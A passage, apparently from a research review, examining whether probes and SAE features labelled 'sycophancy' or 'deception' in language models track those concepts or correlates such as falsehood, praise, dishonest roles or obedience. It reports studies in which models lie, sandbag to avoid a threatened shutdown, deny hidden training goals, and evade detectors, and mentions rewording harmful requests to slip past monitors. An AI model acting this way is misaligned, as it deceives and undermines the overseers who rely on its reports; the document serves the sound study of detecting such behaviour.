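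Suppose that agreement shifts the activity by **a** and disagreement by −**a**, and that a false answer shifts it by **f** and a true one by −**f**. If the four cells are equally common, the difference in means for sycophantic agreement points along **a** + **f**, and for genuine agreement along **a** − **f**. If the two signals are also at right angles, the cosine similarity of these directions is

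$$\frac{\lVert a \rVert^2 - \lVert f \rVert^2}{\lVert a \rVert^2 + \lVert f \rVert^2}$$

This gives 0.99 when the falsehood signal is 7% as strong as the agreement signal, and 0.07 when it is 93% as strong. The separation that appears between layers 10 and 25 could therefore mean only that the model needs some layers to compute whether an answer is false.

Selective steering has the same explanation. Adding **a** + **f** pushes the model towards agreeing and answering falsely. Both pushes make the model more likely to give the user's answer when the user is wrong, but they oppose each other when the user is right, so genuine agreement hardly changes.

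The two kinds of disagreement would help to decide between these accounts, but the analysis put them in one class. With **a** and **f** of length 1, the scores along the "sycophantic agreement" direction (up to a constant factor) should be:

| Reply | If agreement and falsehood add up | If the direction is specific to sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 2 | high |
| Genuine agreement | 0 | low |
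| Incorrect disagreement | 0 | low |
| Correct disagreement | −2 | low |

If incorrect disagreements scored well above correct ones, "sycophancy" would be the wrong label for the direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues call the relation between sycophantic agreement and honesty an open question.

Evidence from 2026 on the role of falsehood is mixed. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared a "sycophancy" direction with one for false statements in twelve models. Many of the same attention heads, which move information between tokens, contributed most to both directions, with a median overlap of 67%. The heads' outputs were also similar for the two tasks, with cosine similarities of 0.43 to 0.81. For agreement on matters of opinion, where nothing is true or false, the similarity was below 0.14. Intervening on the shared heads of one small model greatly changed how often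 it gave in to users but barely affected its accuracy on factual statements. Pandey concludes that models register the user's error and agree anyway.

The result supports the first half of that conclusion better than it supports the label "sycophancy". Pandey built the direction by comparing prompts in which the user was wrong with prompts in which the user was right, and read the model's activity before it replied. The contrast is therefore between false and true user opinions, whether or not the model goes on to agree. One of the models, Llama-3.3-70B, had a sycophancy rate of only 3.5%, yet 71% of its top heads overlapped. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, make the same criticism, that heads found this way probably reflect truthfulness.

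If sycophantic replies carried an ordinary falsehood signal, a probe for falsehood should detect them. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers to science questions. A probe trained on all the data, including sycophancy, did well on everything, so a common direction does exist. Probes transferred better in models without chat training. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the AUROC on sycophancy was 0.74 before that training and 0.62 after.

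This counts against the simplest version of the falsehood account, but the two sets of questions differ. Few models would stop representing 18 − 12 = 6 as true. In Ying and colleagues' prompts, a user with a doctorate gave an opinion on a difficult question, which might have led the model to revise its answer. The reply would then be false without the model representing it as false.

### Does it matter that the user said it?

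If models revise their answers in this way, the "user" part of the label may be wrong too. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) took questions that four recent models answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The prompts attributed the same claim to the user, to a neutral third party or to a credible source such as an expert or a textbook. Models followed the user more often than the neutral third party, but followed credible sources far more often than the user. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, which is hard to explain if the model was seeking the user's approval.

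In two smaller models, the researchers also found 1,000 weights, about one in ten million, whose removal reduced deference to users while leaving general abilities largely intact. They had chosen these weights using only examples of sycophancy, but removing them also made the models less willing to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from credible sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they used new examples of sycophancy, so the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights but not all.

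A direction labelled "sycophantic agreement" might partly represent adopting an answer from the prompt, whoever gives it. Vennemeyer and colleagues' grid cannot rule this out because it varies whether the claim is true but not who makes it. Adding the same claims attributed to a textbook would double the number of cells and test this possibility directly.

Chen and colleagues found a small set of early attention heads that carried a user's stated wrong opinion to the end of the prompt, several layers before the model settled on an answer. As a control, they swapped the letters on multiple-choice answers with no opinion present. This also changed the letter the model chose, but did not involve the early heads. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, so the heads were not just copying a word or letter.

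When the user asked only "Are you sure?", just four of the ten heads were the same, and some of the others seemed to suppress the model's original answer. "User's stated opinion" describes the early heads better than "sycophancy", though the first label needs to be tested with correct opinions as well.

### When is praise excessive?

Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) treated all praise as sycophantic because they intended their prompts to make every compliment undeserved. The resulting direction could equally well be labelled "praise". Separating sycophancy from praise requires examples in which the same compliment is sometimes deserved.

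Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, provide a way of deciding when it is. They rate the quality of what the user wrote, *V*, and the ability one would expect of that user, *E*, each from 0 to 1. The amount of praise that is warranted, *W*, rises with the difference between them, and praise is excessive to the extent that the actual amount, *P*, exceeds it:

$$W = \alpha\,\sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta_1 (V - E)\big), \qquad \text{excess} = \max(0,\; P - W)$$

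The logistic function σ keeps *W* between 0 and α, and the researchers fitted the constants to human judgements. They did this separately for praise of the person, the effort and the result, then combined the three excesses. A correct sum has *V* = 1. If *E* is 0.2 for a five-year-old and 1 for a professor (invented figures), *V* − *E* is 0.8 for the child and 0 for the professor, so "Great job!" may be deserved for the child but excessive for the professor.

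On held-out replies, this score had an AUROC of 0.919 for identifying the replies that annotators considered excessive. GPT-5.4 reached 0.700 when given the whole conversation and asked to judge. The amount of praise alone, with no information about the user or the quality of the work, reached 0.851. A feature that represented only praise would therefore look like a good detector of sycophantic praise.

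The correlation is this strong partly because models adjust their praise so little to what is warranted. When the researchers sorted GPT-5.4's conversations into ten groups by how much praise was warranted, the average warranted amount rose almost 200-fold from the lowest group to the highest, while the actual amount rose about fourfold. Excessive praise also varies by subject. By the same measure, it appeared in 53.9% of GPT-5.4's replies on moral reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 41.9% on moral reasoning but only 0.3% on chemistry. A "sycophantic praise" feature found in ordinary conversations might therefore represent talk about moral questions.

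These experiments measured only what models wrote, so nobody yet knows whether any model represents excessive praise separately from praise in general. One could test this by showing a model the same compliment addressed to a child and to a professor for the same answer, and then to one professor for a trivial answer and for an impressive one. What counts as excessive would still be partly a matter of opinion. Two experienced teachers agreed only moderately with each other about which replies were excessive (a kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and less with the researchers (0.45).

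### Three motives for agreeing

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy by apparent motive. They instructed the model Gemma-2-9B to play someone who values harmony, someone who charms people to win approval, or someone who fears conflict. A fourth persona was balanced and honest. The model responded as each persona to the same 948 situations, such as a doctor praising a patient who has private doubts about her treatment.

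A linear probe on the model's activations separated the personas perfectly. GPT-4o-mini, given only the replies, identified the right persona 57.8% of the time when choosing among these four and a fifth that resisted sycophancy, where guessing would give 20%. It recognised the conflict-avoidant persona only 18.7% of the time. Of 96 attention heads, 26 mattered more for the harmony-seeking persona than for the other two sycophantic ones, and none was specific to either of those two.

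However, the personas came from different instructions, and the researchers read the activity at the end of the prompt, before any reply. A probe could separate the personas perfectly by detecting which instructions the model had just read. Jain and colleagues addressed this with 80 situations that contained no persona, and a new probe separated the three motives with 96.7% accuracy. But each motive had its own kind of situation, in which someone vulnerable wanted reassurance, a promotion was at stake, or the other person was hostile. The probe may have been detecting hostility rather than a tendency to avoid conflict. A probe trained on the personas got 35% right on these situations at the same layer, where guessing gives 33%. After the researchers corrected for the overall shift between the two kinds of prompt, it reached 58%, and 82% at a later layer, so some of what it learned from the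 personas did transfer. They acknowledge that regularities in the text of the situations might explain the separation.

Jain and colleagues' most surprising result is that the model's internal activity and its replies resembled different personas. With the honest persona, the model's activity was closest to the conflict-avoidant persona in 84.7% of cases, but its replies were closest to the approval-seeking one in 54.2%. The researchers infer that the model is conflict-avoidant by default and only sounds ingratiating.

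That goes further than the evidence. One of the three had to be closest to the honest persona, even if all three were far from it, and the honest persona formed a perfectly separate cluster. Its average similarity to the three sets of replies ranged only from 0.61 to 0.65, so small differences decided which was closest. The comparison does show that a ranking based on activity can differ from one based on text, which is a reason not to check an internal label only against a model's replies.

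This division by apparent motive doesn't match the categories in Vennemeyer and colleagues' grid, where agreeing that 18 − 12 is 5 is sycophantic agreement whether the motive seems to be harmony, approval or fear. Both studies found flattery distinct. In Jain and colleagues' study, it was the only one of six rated qualities that clearly distinguished the three personas' replies. But Jain and colleagues also found that the forms of sycophancy share a large common component, while Vennemeyer and colleagues found praise almost unrelated to agreement. This may be because Jain and colleagues compared each sycophantic persona with an honest one, so anything involved in playing an accommodating character would appear in all three.

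The answer can also depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) used the idea of a double dissociation to compare giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In Gemma-3-12B, the steering directions for the two behaviours had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and a probe trained on facts had an AUROC of 0.91 on opinions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was −0.11 and the AUROC was 0.61. The researchers warn that accidental differences between their datasets may remain. Even so, both models faced the same kinds of conversation, and the label "gives in to the user" would suit either direction in Gemma much better than either direction in Llama.

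## Do "deception" features respond to lying or to its usual settings?

A lie can have exactly the same words as an honest reply. "I don't know the answer" is honest from a model that doesn't know and a lie from one that does. Models also seldom lie spontaneously, so researchers who want examples give them a role, a threat or an instruction to deceive. A feature labelled "deception" might respond to lying or to something that usually accompanies it:

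| Reply | Model is lying | Text is about lying | Model is playing a role | Statement is false | Model has changed its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays a crooked car dealer and hides a fault | high | high | high | high | high |
| Summarises a news report on a fraud trial | low | high | low | low | low |
| Plays an honest doctor and gives sound advice | low | low | high | low | low |
| Repeats a myth that it learned as fact | low | low | low | high | low |
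| Rechecks a sum and corrects its mistake | low | low | low | low | high |
| Denies a hidden goal whenever anyone asks | high | low | low | high | low |

All five readings fit the car dealer, and many tests of deception detectors use replies of that kind.

### Training on half the lies and testing on the rest

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested whether a detector trained on some kinds of lie would recognise others. They asked a model each question neutrally and took its answer as its belief, then asked again under pressure. If the second answer contradicted the first, GPT-5 reviewed it as a candidate lie, with full information about the case.

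The dataset has about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families, across 12 settings. In one setting, the prompt included a warning to a chess program that its developers would shut it down if its rating passed 1,200. The program chose the worse of two moves and defended that choice when challenged. In another setting, a star marked a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The model chose that answer and didn't mention the star when it explained its choice.

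The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half the lie types to answer questions such as "Did you lie?" about a transcript. On those types, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than the same models without fine-tuning. Combining more datasets did not help with unfamiliar lies.

Detectors trained on a model's denials that it could draw pictures with text characters also worked on the chess lies. Those trained on factual lies did not work on role-play, and training on other types of lie hardly helped detect deliberate underperformance. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did. Their published examples make this plausible. Only the lying chess player's prompt mentions a threat, so a detector could do well largely by recognising the threat. But the drawing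 and chess lies share little vocabulary. Both are false claims of inability, so the detector trained on drawing may have learned that narrow concept rather than a surface property.

The identity of the model that wrote a text can also correlate with lying. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues) tested a detector that reads only text. It caught 89% of cases of deliberate underperformance when the honest and deceptive texts came from a mixture of models, but 2% when they came from the same model.

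Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned whole models, so their result is evidence about the training data, which could mislead a probe in the same way, but not direct evidence about any single feature. The result also doesn't show that language models cannot recognise lies. The much larger Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers asked it directly, with no fine-tuning. That figure may be somewhat too high, because another language model had decided which replies counted as lies.

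### When the labels are wrong

GPT-5's review changed about 25% of the labels overall and 46% of those for "self-sycophancy", in which a model defends its own earlier answers against the evidence. The original labels counted any switch towards the suggested answer as sycophantic, but adding a hint sometimes changes a model's answer at random, in either direction. GPT-5 was not fully reliable either, agreeing with a human annotator on all ten sycophancy examples but on only seven of ten unfaithful explanations and six of ten lies in games.

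Wrong labels limit the score that even a perfect detector can get. Suppose that half the examples are lies and that a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random. A perfect lie detector's AUROC is then

$$(1-e)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2e(1-e) = 1 - e$$

The first term covers pairs in which both labels are right. The second covers pairs in which one label is wrong, so both replies are lies or both are honest, and the detector does no better than chance. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, the perfect detector would score 0.75, which is the highest score the fine-tuned detectors reached on unfamiliar lies.

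However, the detectors could not have scored 0.95 on familiar types if more than about 5% of those labels had been wrong at random. So either few errors remained after the review, or the errors followed a pattern. A detector can learn such a pattern within one setting, but the pattern will probably not help it in another.

Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection from Kretschmar and colleagues, has a similar problem. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes three of its lie types. In the first two, a model denies knowing an answer or chooses a different answer than usual because the user has stated a harmful purpose. In the third, it claims the opposite of its established description of itself. Kretschmar and colleagues reported that detectors performed close to chance in many settings.

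Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, checked the labels for the second type. Their automated reviewer disagreed with the official answer in 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. The difference makes sense because a model is more likely to change its answer when a question has no clear right answer. Cooney et al. do not know how much these errors affected the published results.

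### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Better reviewing may not solve the problem. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on *strategic* deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. They argue that researchers have few examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, because three other kinds of behaviour look much like it.

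The first is misleading by reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads a predator by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent might think. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the opossum. One way to test for the difference is to change what the target believes and see whether the behaviour changes. A dog that whines at the door as though it needs the toilet, and keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, has probably just learned that whining gets it into the garden.

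Role-play is the second setting. A prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a scene describing its own rigid posture and steady voice. It seems to have treated the prompt as a request for fiction. If so, it was no more lying than an actor is. Hopkins and colleagues took both their factual lies and their role-play from MASK, and considered the role-play labels less certain. A detector that did not flag the role-play replies may therefore sometimes have been right.

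Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief, then "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, even though it contradicted what Gemini says without the prompt. A check like the one Hopkins and colleagues used, which compares a neutral answer with a later one, could label this a lie.

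Researchers could avoid questions of intent by looking only for statements that a model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues think this is promising, but role-play and changed beliefs complicate this approach too. They also doubt that every kind of deception must share an internal mechanism. A chess program may often make a certain kind of attack without any one part being responsible for it. Deception in a model could be similar, in which case no feature should be labelled "deception".

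Their argument shows that a high score on a doubtful test is weak evidence that a detector works, but not that detectors fail. Low scores on such a test are equally hard to interpret.

### "Deception" units that stayed inactive

The automatic label "deception" on an SAE unit often means only that the passages that activated it were about deceit. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) examined whether such units are active when a model itself lies. They adapted a party game with a hidden villain and wrote a transcript of its first rounds. The model then takes its turn as the villain, with the other players demanding to know which side it is on. If it tells the truth, it will probably lose. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

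They examined labelled units in a Gemma model during these lies. Units labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the examples. Only a unit for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, they turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down, but the model kept lying. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method could control some topics.

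The study is preliminary. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and knowing that a model lied "at least once" is not enough to work out how often it lied. The role-play problem is also severe here, because bluffing is part of the game and the user who set it up is not deceived. A feature for intending to mislead the user could correctly stay inactive. Even so, an auditor who took the inactive "deception" units as a sign of honesty would have missed most of the lies that DeLeeuw and colleagues examined in the Gemma model.

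DeLeeuw and colleagues report more success in a second experiment, in which a simulated trader could act on an illegal tip. Without using any labels, they found that SAE activity separated replies in which the model made the trade from refusals. But the units that differed most between the two groups had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". These units probably detected the trade itself rather than deception about it.

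### Probes that transferred

Other results from 2025 were much better. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues told a model to be either honest or dishonest, had it read true statements of fact, and trained a linear probe to tell the two conditions apart. The probe detected deception in more realistic tests, including role-play and a simulated trader concealing a tip from its manager. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues later found a discrepancy in how the released code set the alarm threshold, and correcting it reduced the figure for role-play from 96% to 73.2%. The correction does not affect how well the probe ranks deceptive replies above honest ones.

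In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested probes in a text version of the game of that name, in which impostors hide among the crew. They trained the probes on prompts that began with words such as "pretend you're a dishonest model", whereas the game's prompts explain the rules and objectives but do not tell anyone to lie. In the game, the probes consistently had an AUROC above 0.95, even when applied only to the deceptive statement and not to the reasoning before it. Two SAE units also detected deception well, but steering with them did not make the model lie less.

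The two SAE results can both be true because the units were chosen differently. DeLeeuw and colleagues chose units by their labels, whereas the two units in *Among Us* stood out because they detected deception. An SAE may well contain "deception" units that do not detect lies, as well as units with other labels that help detect deception.

A dishonest role is a correlate of lying that could explain both sets of successful probes. Every fact in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' training data was true, so the data contained instructions to be dishonest but no lies. In *Among Us*, the impostors have the most reason to lie, and their prompt states their role. A probe that detected a dishonest role might score as well as one that detected lying. Comparing an impostor's lies with the same impostor's true statements would distinguish the two.

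### Lying or disobeying?

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* describes such a test. The researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once in a role such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. A probe could separate the true answers from the false ones by recognising the role. To prevent this, the researchers placed both answers after the prompt that assigned the role, so only the answers differed.

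In another test, the true answer broke an instruction. The prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers as more honest than false ones:

| Training data | Answers under their own prompts | Both answers in the role | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
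| Honest answers and lies, then "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompts (Cundy and Gleave) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false facts, some with orders to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The probe in the third row could not have learned to recognise the prompt, because the prompt was the same for honest and dishonest replies. Its score also hardly fell when both answers came after the same role. But like the first two probes, it rated false replies that followed instructions as more honest than true replies that disobeyed them. In ordinary data, honest replies usually also follow instructions, so these probes seem to have learned to detect obedience.

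For the new probe, the researchers broke that link by including prompts that ordered the model to give wrong answers. The probe then passed the bracket test, as expected, since they had designed its training data for that purpose. Its score of 0.98 on the roles is better evidence, because its training data contained none of those roles. The researchers suspect that more correlates remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on brackets and on two similar tests, but scored 0.17 when both answers came after the role.

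The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is playing a flat-earther. Smith and colleagues might not call that lying. Under a different definition, a probe that follows the character's beliefs is working correctly, although the errors with the brackets would remain. The new probe was trained on true and false statements, so "contradicts the model's usual beliefs" describes it better than "deception".

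### The same denial, true from one model and false from another

Cooney and colleagues tested lies that models had learned in training. One model believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. To check that it held this belief, the researchers looked for it in the model's reasoning and asked for translations into French, where the model chose the feminine form *allée*. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's median AUROC fell from 0.91 on models that lied because of a prompt to 0.75 on models that had learned to lie in training, and the "Did you lie?" probe's fell from 0.87 to 0.75.

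They then gave an ordinary model the secret about gender in a prompt instead of through training. The "Did you lie?" probe recovered to between 0.90 and 0.93, so training the model to lie had probably made the lie hard to detect. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still scored only 0.68, which suggests that it detects this kind of lie poorly whether the lie comes from training or a prompt.

Later in 2026, a much larger training set gave better results on many of the same models. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts and labelled each by whether the model's last reply contradicted something established earlier. In many transcripts, a user asks "Did you answer accurately?" after an honest or a deceptive answer, and the model replies yes or no. All four combinations of answer and reply occur, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting the word "yes" or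 an earlier lie alone. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong.

They then questioned eight models, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probes had to separate a model's false denials of its own goal from its true denials of goals it did not have. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five models, just over 0.8 for two, and 0.63 for one that deliberately underperformed at mathematics. In the clearest comparison, two models each denied having a particular goal, but only one of them had it. The lie could not be identified from the text alone, but the probe separated the two models' denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

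This rules out wording and topic, but not quite familiarity, because the lying model had also been through training about that goal. Familiarity looks less likely in the case of another model, which steered business customers towards a particular cloud provider but behaved normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers and 2% of its denials to free users, although the training was the same. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, with free users, the model takes on a character that in some sense does not believe it has the goal. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would therefore hear a denial that the probe classified as honest.

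Probes were not clearly better than asking the model whether it had been truthful. The researchers asked this after each denial and compared the model's probabilities of answering yes and no. The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913 for this measure and 0.908 for the probe.

### How both sets of results could be right

The older probes did well when the test gave the model a dishonest role or instruction, as their training data had. They often failed when the researchers removed that cue or made it conflict with the truth. One would expect this pattern if the probes were detecting that the model is supposed to be dishonest.

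The newer probes are harder to explain this way. Their training data broke some of the usual links between lying and its settings and contained few wrong labels. Hopkins and colleagues also used varied data, but their labels were less reliable and covered behaviours, such as following the star, that the model may not have been aware of. They fine-tuned smaller models instead of training probes on large ones. Any of these differences could matter, and no one has varied them one at a time.

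When a deception probe fails to transfer to a new dataset, the model probably still contains the information needed to detect deception there. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) examined four of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' datasets, covering role-play, insider trading and deliberate underperformance. In every test set, 100 directions chosen from the training data retained enough information to separate deceptive from honest replies. A probe that fails to transfer may therefore have relied on the wrong directions from that set.

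A good next experiment would be to run Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes on Hopkins and colleagues' 12 settings. If the probes worked on the factual lies and the chess lies but not on the starred answers, "says something it believes to be false" would be a reasonable label. The label "deception" would need further tests, including tests on true statements that a model makes to mislead.

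## What if the concept and its correlate cannot be separated?

To test a "deception" feature on true statements made to mislead, or a "harmful intent" feature on mildly worded harmful requests, a researcher has to find or write such examples. This is usually possible but laborious. Sometimes, though, every attempt introduces a new difference between the two sets of examples being compared, or the combination the researcher needs is impossible by definition. A feature may also respond to a category that neither of the competing labels describes.

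### Matching never ends

A crossed design controls only for the correlates somebody thought of. A critic can always propose another, and the researcher then has to show that it made no difference either. Laws calls this an "eternal null hypothesis". Kolinsky and colleagues (2002) matched living and nonliving items on 17 variables in their study of a patient with a deficit for biological things.

Laws questioned how well such items can still represent their categories. If each variable ruled out a fifth of the remaining pictures, seventeen unrelated variables would leave about 2%, or six of the 260 drawings in the standard set. Those six would not be typical, because researchers usually choose objects to match the less familiar living things. A patient's score on them is therefore weak evidence about common objects such as hammers and chairs. The matching also did not solve the problem of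 ceiling effects. Four healthy people scored 98% and 98.5% on the two halves of Kolinsky and colleagues' matched set.

Matching can even reverse a result. Turnbull and Laws (2000) described a patient, SM, who did worse with living things on unmatched pictures but worse with nonliving things on pictures matched for familiarity and similar properties. Both results may be correct, because the first measures SM's difficulty with an ordinary selection of pictures and the second measures the difficulty that remains when those properties are equal.

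Matching nouns with verbs raises the same difficulty. The nouns in Crepaldi and colleagues' drawings were much easier to picture than the verbs, so matching them would require nouns that are unusually hard to picture, verbs that are unusually easy to picture, or both. Moseley and Pulvermüller concede that nouns and verbs matched precisely for concreteness and relation to action would be far from typical. They argue that abstract words avoid this problem, since "idea" and "think" are typical. But several of the abstract words in their experiment, such as "jape" and "glean", are hardly typical.

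*Intent Laundering* (2026) describes a way to rewrite harmful requests, replacing the alarming language that safety datasets overuse with neutral or positive wording. The rewriting is meant to preserve the malicious aim and every relevant detail. A feature that is active on the rewritten requests cannot be relying on the alarming words. However, people rarely make harmful requests in positive language, and the rewriting may give the requests a recognisable style.

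Whether atypical examples matter depends on the claim being made. A neuropsychologist drawing conclusions about living things in general needs typical examples. A company whose monitor people try to evade also needs atypical examples, because those people will write them. Overmatching is therefore less harmful in safety work, as long as nobody treats the score on such a test as the detection rate in ordinary traffic.

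Although the list of possible correlates is endless, most of them could not explain a given result. A variable has to differ between the two sets and also affect the score:

$$\text{false difference} \approx \text{imbalance between the sets} \times \text{effect on the score}$$

Suppose a feature scores 2 points higher on harmful prompts than on matched harmless ones, and every ten extra words raise its score by 0.1. The harmful prompts would have to be 200 words longer for length to explain the difference, which a critic can check. This calculation can answer objections about variables that someone can name and measure, but it can't rule out an important variable that nobody has thought of.

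### Correlates that are part of the concept

Some correlates should not be removed at all, because they are part of what makes something an instance of the concept. Philosophers call such properties *constitutive*, and they can be thought of as components of the concept. Violent wording is not a component of harmful intent, since someone can ask how to get into a neighbour's bank account without it. Praise is a component of sycophantic praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues define sycophantic praise as praise beyond what is warranted, so a reply with no praise cannot contain any. One cell of the crossed design is therefore empty:

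| | Reply contains praise | Reply contains no praise |
|---|---|---|
| Praise is excessive | sycophantic praise | impossible |
| Praise is not excessive | deserved praise | ordinary reply |

Adding more examples will not balance this design. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the shares of sycophantic praise, deserved praise and ordinary replies in a test set. The covariance between "excessive" and "contains praise" is

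$$a - a(a+b) = ac$$

Sycophancy and praise are uncorrelated only if the set has no sycophantic praise or no ordinary replies. To break the correlation, a researcher has to leave out the ordinary replies and compare sycophantic praise with deserved praise. A detector that responds only to praise then has an AUROC of 0.5 for sycophancy, compared with 0.75 when all three groups are equally common.

Researchers can therefore reasonably hold a component of a concept constant, but they can't reasonably expect the feature to work without it. A correctly labelled "sycophantic praise" feature should stop working when every trace of praise is erased from the model's activity, because praise is part of the concept. Violent wording is not part of harmful intent, so if erasing it stops a "harmful intent" feature from working, that is evidence against the label.

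One way to recognise a component of a concept is to try to describe an instance of the concept without it. The result can depend on the exact label. A request can clearly be harmful without containing alarming words, but it is hard to imagine a harmful *request* whose answer would not enable someone to do something dangerous. Dangerous content in this second sense is therefore a component of a harmful request, but only a correlate of harmful *intent*. A poisoner can ask when the office kitchen is empty, and a toxicologist can ask about lethal doses without meaning any harm. Researchers often use the two labels interchangeably, but the labels need different controls.

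Sycophancy is a less clear case. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that the term also covers behaviour without open agreement or praise, such as leaving a user's mistaken premise uncorrected or withholding criticism that might hurt. One proposed definition has three conditions: the user expresses a belief, a preference or a view of themselves, the model shifts towards it, and the shift comes at the expense of accuracy, independent reasoning or proper correction. Under this definition, agreement and praise are common forms of the shift, but neither is necessary on its own. The shift is part of the definition, so a researcher who controlled for it would have no sycophancy left to detect.

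### A category that nobody proposed

A crossed design usually compares two labels, but the feature may fit neither. For example, neuropsychologists compared "living things" with "visual knowledge" for years before it became clear that patients could lose knowledge of animals and knowledge of plants separately.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as sycophancy. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered open agreement with a user's factual or logical error, 12 covered open praise of the user's abilities, character or work, and only one covered deference that merely implies such praise. They also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94.3% of the experts agreed that sycophancy was a significant problem, differences between the behaviours accounted for only about 18% of the variation in individual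 ratings (a single-rater reliability of 0.184).

The average over all the experts had a reliability of 0.960, which sounds like agreement but follows from their number. For *k* raters whose individual reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average is

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r} = \frac{106 \times 0.184}{1 + 105 \times 0.184} \approx 0.96$$

The low individual figure may exaggerate the disagreement because the researchers reversed the ratings of non-sycophantic behaviours, such as correcting a user's error, before the analysis. Reversing these ratings brings the averages of the 24 behaviours closer together, which leaves less variation for the experts to agree on.

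The experts' disagreement also had a pattern. On average, they gave similar ratings to open and implied deference to a user's opinions (1.13 and 1.20), but they rated behaviour directed at the user as a person much higher when it was open than when it was implied (1.15 and 0.14). Nothing in a model's training requires its categories to match these experts' judgements. The model's category might match one of Ye and colleagues' groups or combine parts of several.

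If a feature's errors form a pattern, the feature may track a category that differs from both the concept and its correlate. Suppose a "sycophancy" feature is active on undeserved praise and on withheld criticism, but inactive when the model agrees with a false sum. "Sparing the user's feelings" would be a better label than either "sycophancy" or "praise". However, some contrived category, such as "weapons, except chemical ones, plus slurs", will fit any set of errors. A new label therefore needs to predict the feature's activity on examples not used to choose it.

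### What does the frog's detector represent?

Philosophers have long discussed a harder version of the problem, in which two properties always occur together. A frog has cells in its visual system that respond to small, dark, moving things. It snaps at flies and at pellets that an experimenter throws past it. In a pond, nearly all small, dark, moving things are flies, and nearly all flies are food. Does the cells' activity represent flies, food, or small, dark, moving things? *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* raises the same question about a type of neuron that might represent "prey, flying insect, small target or black dot". It notes that people disagree about the answer but are reluctant to accept that there isn't one.

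The answer determines what counts as a mistake. The frog is wrong about the pellet if the activity represents flies, but right if it represents small, dark, moving things. Similarly, a feature that is active on "How do I kill a Python process?" may be misrepresenting a harmless prompt as harmful, or correctly representing a violent word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers often regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to genuine representation. Someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down a street as a cat is wrong only because their mental state represents cats.

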